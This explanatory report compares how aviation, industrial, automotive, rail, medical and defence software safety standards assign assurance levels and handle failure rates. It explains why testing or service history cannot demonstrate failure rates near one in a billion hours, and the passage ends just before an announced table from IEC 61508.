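# Why assurance standards for safety-critical software diverge: the shortage of failure data and what it means for certifying AI systems

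## What does it mean to certify software, and what is a failure rate?

Safety-critical software can injure or kill people if it misbehaves. It moves the control surfaces of airliners, holds railway signals at red, shuts down nuclear reactors and applies the brakes in cars. Before it goes into service, somebody has to accept it as safe enough, usually by following an assurance standard, which is a document that sets out what developers must do or show. Aviation has DO-178C, industrial control equipment has IEC 61508, and cars have ISO 26262. The committees behind these standards disagree, sometimes sharply, about what counts as good evidence. One explanation is that hardly anyone publishes how often safety-critical software fails, so each committee worked from a theory it could not check. Regulators now face the same lack of failure data when they rule on machine-learning components, whose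 behaviour developers fit to data instead of writing it line by line.

### Faults, failures and rates

An electric oven can serve as an example for defining the terms. In *Safety-Critical Systems*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Thomas (2017) described the temperature controller of a domestic oven as a system with a fairly small risk, well below that of the interlocking between railway signals and points. Suppose the controller is a small program that reads a temperature sensor and switches the electric heating element through a relay.

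A fault is a defect in the software, its requirements or its design. Suppose an oven's programmer never considered that a cook might change the clock while the timer is running. If a cook does, the program misses the switch-off time and the element stays on. Every oven of that model has this fault, but it has no effect until somebody changes the clock during a timed bake. A failure is an occasion on which the system does not do what safety requires, as when the oven then overheats. An oven that does not heat at all is unreliable but safe, so it has not failed in this sense.

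The programmer may have followed the written requirements to the letter, and whoever wrote them may have forgotten about clocks. That is still a fault. In the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a committee of the US National Academies judged that mistakes in requirements cause far more failures than slips in the code, although the same committee complained that nobody reports software failures systematically, so this is informed opinion more than a count. (Aviation regulators use the word "error" for what is here a fault.)

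The relay can fail too. Its contacts wear a little each time they switch, and they may eventually weld shut and leave the element on. Nobody can predict which oven this will happen to, or when, but the relay's manufacturer can run a thousand relays and count how many weld shut. Engineers call this a random failure, and its causes are physical: wear, corrosion, contamination and ageing. The clock fault causes a systematic failure, which recurs in every copy of the product whenever the same conditions recur. Fitting a new relay fixes a welded contact, but a new controller of the same model will have the same clock fault. Thomas recounts that safety engineers long left systematic failures out of their calculations for electro-mechanical equipment, assuming that good engineering practice would have removed them. These failures are too common in software for that assumption to be reasonable.

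Thomas thinks some engineers are plainly wrong to conclude that software has no failure probability because a given bug either fires or doesn't. The oven's program is deterministic, but cooks vary in what they do and so in when they trigger the bug. The failure rate is the expected number of dangerous failures per hour of operation. If, across all the kitchens that own this oven, somebody changes the clock during a timed bake about once in every 10,000 hours of use, and the oven overheats each time, then the clock fault gives the oven a failure rate of 10^-4 per hour. The rate depends on the operational profile, meaning the range and frequency of conditions that the software meets in use, so in a household that never touches the timer, the rate from this fault is zero. Better statistics on cooks would not reduce the further uncertainty that comes from not knowing about the clock fault in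 the first place.

Failures per hour is the wrong measure for a device that acts only when needed. Many ovens, for example, have a separate cut-out that does nothing until the temperature passes a limit. The better measure for the cut-out is its probability of failure on demand, which is how often it fails when the oven needs it. If the controller overheats the oven at a rate of 10^-4 per hour and the cut-out fails on one demand in a hundred, multiplying the two gives a rate of 10^-6 per hour for unchecked overheating. This calculation is valid only if the controller and the cut-out fail independently. If one program does both jobs, the two figures can't be multiplied, because a single fault may defeat both. Nuclear plants also have protection systems that act only on demand. According to Thomas, the certification target for the software-based system at the Sizewell B reactor in England was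 one failure in a thousand demands.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

Who certifies a product depends on the industry. The maker of an electric oven sold in the European Union checks its own product, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. A firm that builds emergency shutdown controllers for chemical plants often hires an independent assessor to check them against IEC 61508. Airliners need approval from a government regulator, which in the United States is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

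Even in aviation, the FAA leaves much of the oversight to "Designated Engineering Representatives", who are approved by the agency but employed by the manufacturers (Rushby, 2011, *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*). Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, granted that this can look like a conflict of interest. The argument for it is that these engineers know their systems better than an outside reviewer could, and that the arrangement provides more reviewers.

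Whoever decides, certification according to Rushby always means examining an argument that evidence about the system justifies certain claims about its safety. The evidence is of two kinds. Product evidence concerns how the finished software behaves. For the oven, it might include logs from test bakes, some with the clock altered halfway through, or a mathematical proof that the program never leaves the element on above a set temperature. Process evidence concerns how people built and checked the software. It might show that a second engineer reviewed the code, that the programmers followed a coding standard, or that the testers had the right qualifications.

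Process evidence is only indirect evidence about the finished oven. Careful people presumably make fewer mistakes, but only data can show how many fewer. The National Research Council committee held that, because such data are lacking, nobody may declare software dependable on the basis of the method that produced it. It put the burden of proof on the developer, with software "guilty until proven innocent". It still gave process evidence a role, since somebody has to show, for instance, that the program in the ovens on sale is the one the testers examined.

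An assurance standard specifies in advance what evidence is sufficient. Rushby contrasts this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A developer who writes a safety case has to explain the reasoning for one particular product. A committee that writes a standard is in effect building a generic safety case for a whole class of products, but it generally records only the required evidence, not the argument. An oven maker could therefore meet every clause of a standard even though neither the maker nor the assessor could explain why doing so makes the oven safe.

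The standard need not be compulsory. The FAA accepts DO-178 as one means of compliance, but an applicant may propose another. The FAA approves aircraft software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine.

Each standard sets assurance levels, which are grades of rigour tied to the harm that a failure could do. In an oven, the code that controls the heating element would sit at a high level and the code that draws the clock on the display at a low one, provided that the clock cannot affect the heating. In the example above it could, and a hazard analysis is meant to find such links. Aviation has five levels, A to E. DO-178B, the previous edition of the aviation software standard, lists 66 objectives for developers to meet at Level A and applies 28 of them at Level D.

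### Where one in a billion comes from

The best-known number in the field applies to airliners. US regulations require a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable" but give no figure. The figure comes from guidance, currently the FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which accompanied a revision of the rules published that August as *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The circular defines a failure condition, such as the loss of all pitch control, by its effect on the aeroplane and the people in or near it, whatever combination of failures and errors caused it. A catastrophic condition is one that causes multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

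| Severity of the failure condition | Required likelihood | Average probability per flight hour | DO-178 software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely improbable | On the order of 10^-9 or less | A |
| Hazardous | Extremely remote | On the order of 10^-7 or less | B |
| Major | Remote | On the order of 10^-5 or less | C |
| Minor | Probable | On the order of 10^-3 or less, with no calculation required | D |
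| No safety effect | No requirement | None | E |

The average probability per flight hour is the number of times engineers predict the condition will occur over the whole life of every aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. "On the order of" allows some margin, so for the two most severe categories the FAA may accept a result up to three times the stated value.

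The FAA traces the number to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of those came from the design of aircraft systems. They reasoned that a new aircraft should do no worse, which gave a limit of 10^-7 per hour for all system-related catastrophes together. Nobody could tell whether an aircraft met that limit without analysing every system on board numerically, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10^-9 per hour. *System Design and Analysis*, the older guidance of Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), describes the figure of a hundred as "assumed, arbitrarily".

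Accounts differ on how ambitious the target was. The International Federation of Airworthiness puts the existing rate at four system-related accidents per ten million hours and presents the target of one per ten million as an improvement. In the FAA's account, the target only matches the existing rate.

Rushby also derives the same number from a fleet's total flying hours. A hundred aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten catastrophic failure conditions each, there are a hundred conditions, and the rate of each must stay near 10^-9 per hour if none is to occur in the life of the fleet.

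One billion hours is about 114,000 years, far longer than any aircraft flies, so the target only makes sense across many aircraft. In Rushby's fleet, a given condition at exactly 10^-9 has about a one per cent chance of ever occurring. A hundred conditions at that limit would be expected to produce one catastrophe between them, which only loosely fits the phrase "not anticipated to occur". An illustrative modern fleet of 5,000 aircraft, at the same 3,000 hours a year, flies 15 million hours annually, so a hundred conditions at the limit would be expected to bring down three aircraft every two years. In practice, most conditions are presumably well below the limit. The FAA says that the values are not accident-rate goals, that meeting the number alone does not show compliance, and that it has kept them since Concorde because the safety achieved in service, together with fail-safe design, remains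 acceptable. It also forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure.

The billion-hour target applies to a failure condition of the aircraft, and a program is only one possible contributor to it. *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005), however, applied the figure to "the device running your software", as many engineers do in conversation. This shorthand is partly justified when three flight computers run identical copies of one program, because a single systematic fault can defeat all three at once and lead almost directly to the failure condition. Much less depends on the program where there is a separate backup of a different kind. Other regulators set their number for the aircraft as a whole. In its *Design Safety Target Criteria*, the UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA) put the acceptable chance of losing a military aircraft to a technical fault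 at one in a million per flying hour. That rate is a thousand times the civil figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because the military rate covers every system, the structure and the stores together.

An engineer who adds up the contributions to a failure condition can look up a failure rate for a relay, because relays of that type have been run and their failures counted, though the data are seldom very precise. No such data exist for a newly written program. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988) said its methods did not directly apply to software because it is "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" left after development, and it referred developers to the version of DO-178 then in use. The 2024 circular takes the same approach. Where a system is too complex to test exhaustively, developers follow a more rigorous process the worse the consequences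 of a malfunction would be. Rushby calls the result a conundrum. Regulators express the tolerable risk as a rate, but a higher assurance level adds evidence that the code matches its requirements, and it isn't obvious how more of that evidence shows that failures will be rarer. The certifier also has to approve the product before it is sold, when it has no hours in service.

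## How do the main standards differ?

A program that has never run in service has no failure record, and the committees that write assurance standards have dealt with this in different ways. To compare the standards, suppose a program must cut the power to an electric motor if the motor starts turning without a command (a runaway). In an airliner, the motor tilts the tailplane, and a runaway can push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. In a factory, the motor drives a press that a worker loads by hand. In a car, it adds force to the driver's steering. In all three, someone may die if the program misses a runaway.

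### Aircraft: DO-178C

RTCA, an American standards body, published the first DO-178 in 1982 and the current edition, DO-178C, in December 2011. The committee had instructions to stay compatible with the 1992 edition where possible, so DO-178C is an update rather than a rewrite.

The software's level comes from the aircraft's safety assessment, not from DO-178C. If the safety engineers class a runaway tailplane as catastrophic and the motor's software could cause it, that software gets Level A. The level determines which objectives the developer has to meet. An objective is a result, for example that the software's requirements comply with the whole system's requirements. DO-178C also describes activities that would achieve these results, but developers may substitute their own if the regulator agrees. Holloway and Graydon (2018) rewrote the whole of DO-178C as an explicit argument in *Explicate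 ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, and found that they could leave out nearly all the activities.

| Level | Objectives | What the level adds to the one below |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | Nothing to show |
| D | 26 | Plans, version control and quality assurance; a check of the software's requirements against the system's; tests of the finished code against those requirements |
| C | 62 | Detailed "low-level" requirements, and reviews of these, the architecture and the source code; tests that execute every statement |
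| B | 69 | Checks that the requirements and architecture suit the target computer, and that the design and code are verifiable; tests that take every decision both ways; more checks by independent people |
| A | 71 | Tests that isolate the effect of each condition in a decision; a check on machine code that does not trace back to the source; more independence again |

The counts come from *DO-178C Guidance*, a page by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools. Holloway and Graydon describe six new checks and one new test requirement at Level B, which matches the increase from 62 to 69.

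Suppose the motor program contains the instruction "if there is no command and the motor is turning, cut the power". Level C requires only enough coverage to execute that statement, which takes one test with both conditions true. Level B also requires a test in which the power stays on. Level A requires three tests, one with both conditions true and one for each condition in which only that condition is false, to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This is called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC.

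Rapita Systems' table also lists a failure rate for each level, such as 10^-9 for Level A. Many engineers do the same, but DO-178C rules this out. It states that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate" (quoted in Daniels and Tudor, 2022, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*), and that safety engineers can't use rates based on software levels the way they use hardware failure rates. Even *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010), which quotes the same statement from the previous edition, states one page earlier that Level A software corresponds to 10^-9 per flying hour.

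The 10^-9 limit applies to the failure condition, here the runaway tailplane, while the software is assigned only a level. From Level B to Level A, the tolerable probability of the failure condition drops by a factor of a hundred, and the developer must meet two more objectives and use independent checkers more often. DO-178C has no calculation connecting the lower probability to the added requirements. Holloway and Graydon found that everything Level A adds concerns confidence in the evidence, and that the main argument about the software is the same as at Level B.

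The regulator makes the final decision. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an applicant who uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the software's level, submit a set of core documents to the certification office and provide any other data on request. The FAA can also choose not to be involved in the software. DO-178C doesn't require a safety case.

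Service history plays a small role and mostly counts against software. When a manufacturer reuses approved software in another aircraft, the FAA asks about any safety-related problems in earlier installations, and the manufacturer must plan to fix them. If there were none, the original approval stands, provided the software level is still adequate. For software that never went through DO-178, an applicant can propose service history as an alternative way to meet some objectives, if the regulator agrees. Daniels and Tudor, who oppose the idea, report strong industry pressure to accept commercial and open-source software based on its service record, and RTCA has set up a committee to write guidance on this.

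### Industrial equipment: IEC 61508

IEC 61508 covers roughly everything except avionics and medical equipment, according to Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*. It dates from the late 1990s, and the current second edition from 2010. Many industries have their own versions, including one for machinery that the builder of a factory press would normally use. Engineers had previously tried to find and fix everything that could go dangerously wrong. IEC 61508 took a new approach, in which they estimate the risk and reduce it until it is acceptable.

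For the press, the starting point is the machine without the cut-off. Suppose the ordinary controller lets the motor run away once in 10,000 hours, and a worker has a hand inside for a fifth of the time. That would crush one worker every 50,000 hours. If the firm will tolerate one in 100 million hours, the cut-off has to reduce the risk 2,000-fold, so it may fail on no more than one demand in 2,000. (These figures are invented, and the sum assumes that the cut-off and the controller fail independently, as with the oven's cut-out.)

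IEC 61508 converts that requirement into a safety integrity level (SIL). SIL 1 covers functions that fail between once in 10 and once in 100 demands, and each further level is ten times stricter, so one failure in 2,000 demands falls in SIL 3. For functions that work often or continuously, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour, with a range of 10^-6 to 10^-5 for SIL 1 and 10^-9 to 10^-8 for SIL 4.

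The press's cut-off has a target failure rate, and the software in it has to meet that target. Engineers work out the hardware's failure rate by adding up those of its parts. For software, the standard has tables of techniques, and the SIL determines whether each one is recommended against, neutral, recommended or highly recommended. Graydon explains in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* that developers have to use the highly recommended techniques or justify to the assessor why they didn't. At SIL 3, tests that take every branch are highly recommended, while MC/DC and formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and proving what a program does) are only recommended until SIL 4, where they become highly recommended too. From SIL 2 upwards, the tables recommend against software that reconfigures itself while running.

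Following the SIL 3 column does not measure how often the cut-off will fail. Ladkin complains that the software requirements call mostly for process evidence, and that the names of the techniques are too vague to check, since "formal methods" could mean any of hundreds of things. In his example, a summer intern uses a theorem prover to show that a design meets its requirements. The developer can then tick the box for formal methods, even if the intern misread the requirements or worked from a different design from the one in the product. Ladkin proposed listing 26 specific tasks for which formal methods were ready, and having the assessor ask whether the developer had done each one.

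IEC 61508 accepts some statistical evidence. For validating software at SIL 4, it highly recommends probabilistic testing, in which developers run the program on inputs drawn from its expected use and infer a failure rate. It also lets them reuse software that is "proven in use". An annex, offered only as guidance, gives the failure-free experience needed for each level, which runs into billions of hours for continuous operation at SIL 4. DO-178C has nothing comparable, and states that current methods for predicting software reliability from development metrics do not give trustworthy results. The two committees therefore disagree about whether statistics can provide useful evidence about software, as well as about how to write a standard.

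An independent person can assess the work at SIL 1, but at SIL 4 the assessor has to come from an independent organisation. The standard requires documents showing that the system is fit for its purpose. Ladkin says many people call these documents a safety case, although the standard doesn't specify the explicit argument that the term usually implies.

### Cars: ISO 26262

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) adapts IEC 61508 for road vehicles but sets levels differently. For a fault such as the steering motor turning the wheel on its own, engineers consider various driving situations. They score how badly people could be hurt in each, how often drivers are in that situation, and whether an ordinary driver could keep control. A violent pull on the wheel at motorway speed gets the top score on all three scales, which gives ASIL D, the highest of four automotive safety integrity levels. Each point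 dropped on any scale lowers the level by one step, so if most drivers could hold the car straight, the level would be C. Below ASIL A, ordinary quality management is enough.

Graydon points out that engineers do this scoring as if the steering had no internal safety mechanisms. The cut-off therefore can't lower the level of the hazard it guards against. Developers can split a requirement afterwards, for example by assigning an ASIL D requirement to two sufficiently independent elements and building each to ASIL B. The scoring uses no failure rates and produces none for the software. ISO 26262 does set a numerical target for random hardware failures, 10^-8 per hour at ASIL D, but it doesn't cover bugs in the steering program.

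The software part of ISO 26262, the automotive standard, resembles IEC 61508, with tables of methods and grades of recommendation. At ASIL D, the highest level, MC/DC is highly recommended but formal verification is only recommended, so a manufacturer can build steering software to that level without proving anything about it mathematically. The manufacturer has to compile a safety case and have people outside the development team review it. At ASIL D, the assessors must be independent of the team in management and resources, although they can work for the same company. The manufacturer may also reuse a component based on its field record. For ASIL D, that record has to support a rate of less than one potentially dangerous incident per billion hours, which takes a very large amount of driving to show, even for a popular model.

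### Railways, medical devices and defence

European railways long used EN 50128, which takes the SILs from IEC 61508 and has its own tables of techniques. Its successor, EN 50716, appeared in 2023 and also replaced a separate standard for software on board trains. A companion standard, EN 50129, connects the SIL of a signalling function to a tolerable rate of dangerous failures and requires a safety case. As in IEC 61508, the rate applies to the function, and the standards set out techniques for the software. An assessor independent of the project examines the result.

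The medical device standard IEC 62304, published in 2006 and amended in 2015, instead requires manufacturers to assume that the software will fail. If an infusion pump's motor could run out of control and deliver a fatal overdose, they consider what besides the software would prevent the death. If a mechanical limiter reduces the risk to an acceptable level, the software may be placed in Class A, which has few requirements. Without such protection it is in Class C, for software that could contribute to death or serious injury, and developers must document a detailed design for each unit of code. IEC 62304 specifies tasks but not the methods for doing them. Manufacturers manage the remaining risk under another standard, ISO 14971, and the regulator or an approved body examines the file. For older software already on the market, manufacturers can use its post-sale record as part of the justification.

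MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, dates from 2012 and was revised in 2023. It states that a software function's probability of failure is hard to determine and cannot be based on historical data. Engineers instead rate software by the severity of a possible accident and how much control the software has. A program that can fire a weapon by itself is rated more critical than one that only advises an operator who has other sources of information. The rating determines how much analysis and safety testing the software gets. If the contractor skips that work, the department doesn't have to reject the system, but an official of suitable seniority must accept the higher risk in writing, and for the most critical software that official must be very senior.

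Britain's Ministry of Defence was once among the strictest in prescribing methods, but has since moved furthest from doing so. Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, called its draft standard 00-55 "highly contentious" because it made formal methods compulsory for critical software, while DO-178B and the draft of IEC 61508 mentioned them only as options. The ministry later dropped that approach. Def Stan 00-56 (issue 7, 2017) requires the contractor to produce a safety case and largely lets the contractor choose the evidence. The 2007 issue, as quoted by Habli and colleagues, asks for quantitative integrity requirements for complex electronic elements, but the contractor derives these for each system instead of using a fixed scale of levels. The ministry's project team reviews the safety case, often with an independent auditor.

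### The standards side by side

| Standard | What sets the level | Is a number attached? | Methods or objectives? | Safety case required? | Does service history count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C (aircraft) | Severity of the aircraft's failure condition | Not to the software; the text rules it out | Objectives | No | For reused software, and as an agreed alternative for some objectives |
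| IEC 61508 (industry) | Risk reduction needed from the safety function | Yes, a band for each level, but software gets techniques | Methods, graded by level | Equivalent documents, without a set form of argument | Yes, as "proven in use" |
| ISO 26262 (cars) | Severity, exposure and controllability | Only for random hardware failures | Methods, graded by level | Yes | Yes, as "proven in use" |
| EN 50716 (rail) | Tolerable failure rate of the function, from companion standards | Yes for the function, no for the software | Methods, graded by level | Yes, under EN 50129 | A little; reused software needs extra analysis |
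| IEC 62304 (medical) | Worst harm, after protection outside the software | No; it assumes that the software fails | Tasks, with methods left open | No, but a risk management file | For older software already on the market |
| MIL-STD-882E (US defence) | Severity and the software's degree of control | No | Broad analysis and testing tasks | No, though contracts may ask for a safety report | Not as a basis for a failure probability |
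| Def Stan 00-56 (UK defence) | No fixed levels | Targets for the particular system | Neither; goals for the contractor to meet | Yes | As evidence within the safety case |

The levels are less alike than they look in the table. SIL 4 and Level A are both the highest on their scales, but SIL 4 applies to a function that reduces risk, and Level A applies to software that could contribute to a catastrophe. Even within one standard, a level can mean several things. Graydon separates the confidence people need in the system, the confidence they need in each component, and the confidence the evidence actually provides. An engineer who says that the press's cut-off "is SIL 3" might mean any of these, but the last is the one that matters to a worker with a hand in the press.

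### Three theories of safety

Each standard relies on some reason why complying with it should make a system safe, and the committees have mostly left that reason unstated.

IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and the railway standards rest on the theory that rigour lowers failure rates. On this theory, the press's cut-off will fail less often if its developers specify more carefully, test more thoroughly and use more of the recommended techniques, and the SIL 3 column sets about the right amount of care for one failure in 2,000 demands. It is plausible that more care reduces failures, but the standard contains no data for the much more specific claim that the SIL 3 column matches that failure rate. Habli and colleagues quote the safety specialist Felix Redmill, who attributed the matching of techniques to SILs to "value judgements".

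Habli and colleagues also argue that the theory substitutes one kind of uncertainty for another. How often the cut-off fails depends on chance events in the factory (aleatoric uncertainty), whereas an assessor's confidence in the program depends on what the assessor knows (epistemic uncertainty). A careful process can make the assessor more confident, but somebody still has to justify equating a given level of confidence with a given failure rate. Habli and colleagues want developers to write down that justification for each product.

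DO-178C depends on a different theory, that a program is safe if its requirements contain everything safety needs and it meets them all. As Holloway and Graydon explain, a separate safety process works out everything the tailplane software must do for the aircraft to be safe, and passes this on as requirements. The developers then show that the program meets them. If programmers add a requirement of their own, such as a time limit on how long the motor may run, they must send it to the safety engineers in case it creates a new hazard.

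Holloway and Graydon say that equating correctness with safety is not justified in general, and that it works for DO-178C only because a separate process handles safety. If the safety engineers miss a hazard, or write a requirement that drives the tailplane the wrong way, DO-178C helps to produce a program that reliably does the wrong thing. They suggest that some critics of DO-178C have missed this dependence because it is hard to see in the text, and they warn that keeping the safety process separate may become harder as software takes over more of an aircraft's functions. DO-178C alone would be a poor choice for an industry in which programmers write their own requirements.

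The correctness theory also doesn't explain why there are levels. A program either meets its requirements or doesn't, and the aircraft's safety engineers want the tailplane program to meet them every time. To explain why 26 objectives are enough for Level D software, one has to add that fewer checks leave more mistakes and that mistakes matter less at that level, which is the rigour theory without the numbers. When Holloway and Graydon looked in DO-178C and its supporting documents for the reasons behind particular objectives, they usually found none. They report that committee members had tried to write a comprehensive rationale. Nearly everyone agreed that the objectives were necessary, but they agreed little about why, and even less about why an objective should start at a particular level.

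Def Stan 00-56 is based on the idea that a sound argument gives safety. The contractor writes the safety case, and a reviewer looks for flaws in it. Fenton and Neil trace the wider use of safety cases in Britain to the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, after which Lord Cullen recommended that offshore operators assess their own risks instead of following detailed rules. The advantage of a safety case is that the reasons are written down. For the press, the contractor would have to explain why the tests of the cut-off resemble what happens on the factory floor, whereas a checklist of techniques requires no such explanation.

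Safety cases are difficult to review because the reviewer has to recognise a bad argument. The Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case includes the words "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Holloway and Graydon left those words out when they quoted it, because a document can be presented as a safety case without being any of those things. Evidence about software is also incomplete, so even a good argument only makes its conclusion likely. For example, a tester may never have tried the one combination of inputs that defeats the cut-off. Graydon describes the reviewer as starting from the evidence and estimating the confidence in each claim before moving to the one above. Two competent reviewers may well disagree, and a written argument gives them no failure data to settle the disagreement.

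Aviation regulators have taken some interest in arguments too. By the time Holloway and Graydon finished their work in 2018, the FAA was drafting a short set of "overarching properties" that applicants might eventually use as an optional alternative to the existing approach. Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction of DO-178C informed the first draft, and researchers were trying out safety-case methods to judge whether a product had the properties. An applicant who took this route would have to supply the reasons that the DO-178C committee could not agree on.

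## Can testing or service history prove a failure rate?

IEC 61508 accepts some statistical evidence about software, and DO-178C mostly doesn't. Engineers on both sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether it applies to software. Even if it does, they can't use it to show a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour before an aircraft enters service.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, so that it is equally likely to fail in any hour it runs. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is then e^(-λt). A program that fails once in 1,000 hours on average has a 37 per cent chance (e^-1) of passing a 1,000-hour test, so passing is poor evidence of a better rate. Its chance of lasting 3,000 hours is only 5 per cent (e^-3), so a tester who sees 3,000 hours without a failure can rule out a rate of one in 1,000 hours or worse with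 95 per cent confidence.

After t failure-free hours, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate λ is ln 20 / t, or about 3/t, which comes from setting e^(-λt) equal to 0.05 and solving for λ. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound is ln 100 / t, or about 4.6/t. A single failure during the test raises the 95 per cent bound to about 4.7/t.

The same calculation works for a program that acts only when called on, with demands in place of hours. The cut-off on the factory press is allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 2,000, so its developers need about 6,000 simulated runaways without a failure for 95 per cent confidence, or about 9,200 for 99 per cent. If a test rig can simulate a runaway every ten seconds, 6,000 of them take less than 17 hours.

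To show with 95 per cent confidence that the airliner's tailplane program fails no more than 10^-9 times per hour, its developers need three billion failure-free hours. That would take 342,000 years on one computer, or 525,000 years at 99 per cent confidence. At 95 per cent confidence, a laboratory running 1,000 copies day and night would need 342 years. Airlines flying 5,000 aircraft for 3,000 hours a year each would need 200 years, carrying passengers the whole time. A large but conceivable test, with 100 copies running for a full year without failure, would collect 876,000 hours and support a rate of about 3.4 × 10^-6 per hour, which is roughly 3,400 times too high.

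An upper bound on the failure rate λ doesn't directly give the probability that the program will survive the next flight. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives that probability with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with beliefs about the failure rate and revises them as data arrive. If the observer starts by treating every rate as equally likely, then after t0 hours without failure their belief about λ has the density t0·e^(-λt0). Averaging e^(-λt), the chance of surviving a further t hours, over that density gives t0/(t0 + t).

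If t equals t0, this comes to one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 99 per cent chance of surviving a ten-hour flight, but only an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours. An observer who wants even odds on a billion hours has to watch a billion clean hours first. (The same observer would put 95 per cent probability on a rate below 3/t0, so the Bayesian and the conventional calculations agree here.)

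Littlewood and Strigini conceded that nobody starts out this ignorant, since an engineer may have reason to trust the developers or their methods. They asked what an engineer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after only 1,000 failure-free hours, that a program has a 50 per cent chance of running for a million hours without failure. In the examples they worked out, the engineer had to start with a probability of at least 46 per cent, so the test added almost nothing. A strong starting belief is also hard to justify. If an observer who initially knew nothing about a development method sees it produce ten ultra-reliable programs in ten attempts, the chance that the eleventh will be ultra-reliable is only 11/12, and few developers could document even ten successes.

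Engineers may well build a program that has a failure rate of 10^-9 on the day it ships, but these results imply that nobody will be able to tell until it has run for a very long time.

### Ways around the billion hours

NASA researchers had looked for ways around the problem and found none. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a test in which engineers run many copies of a system and wait for some to fail. Their target was a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10^-9 per hour. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would take 114 years to arrive on average. But one failure isn't enough to tell a good system from a bad one. A test that rejects a good system only 5 per cent of the time, and passes one ten times worse only about 1 per cent of the time, has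 to continue until the third failure, which would take 342 years on average. Butler and Finelli added that few test budgets allow for more than ten copies of such expensive equipment.

Engineers can sometimes run tests faster than real time. If a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing is enough even for this target. But flight-control computers read their inputs ten times a second or more, so testing them at a tenth of a second per input is no faster than flying. Programs that handle inputs less often also tend to do more work on each one, and somebody has to check every answer. The press's cut-off avoids these problems because runaways are rare and quick to simulate, and because its target is modest.

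Most test programmes also fix the causes of the failures they find, and reliability growth models try to give the repaired program credit for the improvement. They fit a curve to the failure rates of successive versions and extend it to the latest one. Butler and Finelli applied a simple growth model to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed six faults. According to the fitted line, the testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years of running. For five of the six programs in the experiment, finding the last fault alone would take between 150,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates rest on the generous assumption that the line stays straight far beyond the data.

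Data from real projects also show diminishing returns from debugging. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) examines the debugging of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the system's estimated mean time to failure was 289 seconds, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the estimate had risen to 1,054 seconds, but testing had taken 71 times that long. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to turn up early, so later repairs improve reliability less. In some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each have caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running.

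A repair may also introduce a new fault, and the program's earlier record puts no limit on how bad that fault could be. Littlewood considers this the most serious objection to using growth models for safety-critical software, whatever the reliability target. His conservative solution is to treat a repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free time since the last change, so each repair resets t to zero.

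That leaves redundancy, which works well for hardware. Suppose three teams each write a version of the tailplane program, and the computer uses the majority result. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the versions fail independently, the chance that two or more fail together is about 3 × 10^-12 per execution. At one execution a second, that is about 10^-8 per hour, and the developers only had to test each version to one failure in a million executions. Butler and Finelli pointed out that without independence, the three versions could fail together at any rate from zero to about one failure per hundred hours.

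Testing can't confirm that versions fail independently, because joint failures are too rare to observe in a practical amount of time. In one of their scenarios, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers could test for a hundred years and probably never see a joint failure. They might then assume independence and claim a rate of 3 × 10^-10 per hour, when the true rate is over 300 times higher. Experiments can show that versions do not fail independently, though. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. Joint failures were far more common than independence predicts. Some inputs are harder than others, so programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same ones.

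Redundancy still helped. Daniels and Tudor cite Les Hatton, who reanalyzed the Knight and Leveson data and estimated that three voting versions would be five to nine times more reliable than a single one. That is far less than the million-fold gains expected in theory if versions fail independently. Regulators have also disagreed about what to require. According to Daniels and Tudor, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told a meeting that it would not accept a careful development process as the only protection against a common error that disables all flight controls. The FAA took a different view, and the two agencies were trying to align their positions in 2022. Daniels and Tudor traced EASA's position to a draft that it never formally issued and a position paper since withdrawn. In their reading, the three studies cited in the position paper did not support EASA's position.

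### The hours in IEC 61508

Annex D of IEC 61508-7 applies the basic formula to software that already has a record of operation. The table gives the record a developer needs for each SIL. The last column, which is not in the standard, shows how long 1,000 copies would have to run to build up that record.

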